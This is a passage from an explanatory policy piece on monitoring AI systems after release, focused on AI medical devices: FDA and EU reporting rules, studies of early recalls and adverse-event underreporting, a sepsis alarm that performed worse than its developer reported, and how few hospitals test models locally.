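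There is no direct evidence that periodic reports help in medicine, and an AI report that repeats old test results would probably achieve little. It would be better to require developers to try again on a fixed date, with the best scaffolds then available, to get the model to do what they had reported it could not do. They could do this less often for models with little potential for harm, which would answer most of the objection.

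### AI medical devices

AI that reads scans or warns of illness is subject to medical rules as well as AI rules, at least on paper. In the US, the manufacturer of an AI device must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA. Since 2022, US law has also let manufacturers get advance approval for a plan to modify their software, so they can retrain a model within agreed limits without applying again each time. In the EU, medical device law already applies, but lawmakers have postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products until August 2, 2028, according to 高. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be the contact point for supervision.

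Problems with AI-enabled medical devices often emerge soon after authorisation. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Branden Lee, Tinglong Dai and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 devices that the FDA had authorised. Sixty of them accounted for 182 recalls, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

The FDA's reporting system captures little of this. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Boris Babic, Glenn Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found fewer than 1,000 adverse event reports for more than 800 AI devices between 2010 and 2023, nearly all about a handful of products. The reporting forms were designed for equipment that breaks, and they have no good place to record that a model has become less accurate because a hospital's patients differ from those in its training data. A doctor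 may not notice such a decline, since each wrong answer looks like an ordinary mistake.

Somebody has to compare the software's predictions with what happened to the patients, and that takes staff and data. Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) made this comparison at the University of Michigan for a widely used sepsis alarm, which the FDA had not reviewed. They measured how often the alarm gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it, where 50% is no better than chance. The developer had reported 76% to 83% for the alarm, but it scored 63% on the hospital's own records.

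Many hospitals don't make such checks. In *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, Paige Nong and colleagues (2025) found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested the models' accuracy on their own patients and 44% had tested for bias. Hospitals with higher profit margins were more likely to test locally, so patients at poorer hospitals were more likely to depend on the developer's original figures.

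The EU Code avoids part of this problem by making developers responsible for monitoring, since they have far more money and data than most of their customers. It also requires them to give the work enough staff and computing power. But it sets no minimum, and a developer that spends less on monitoring will find fewer reasons to update its reports.
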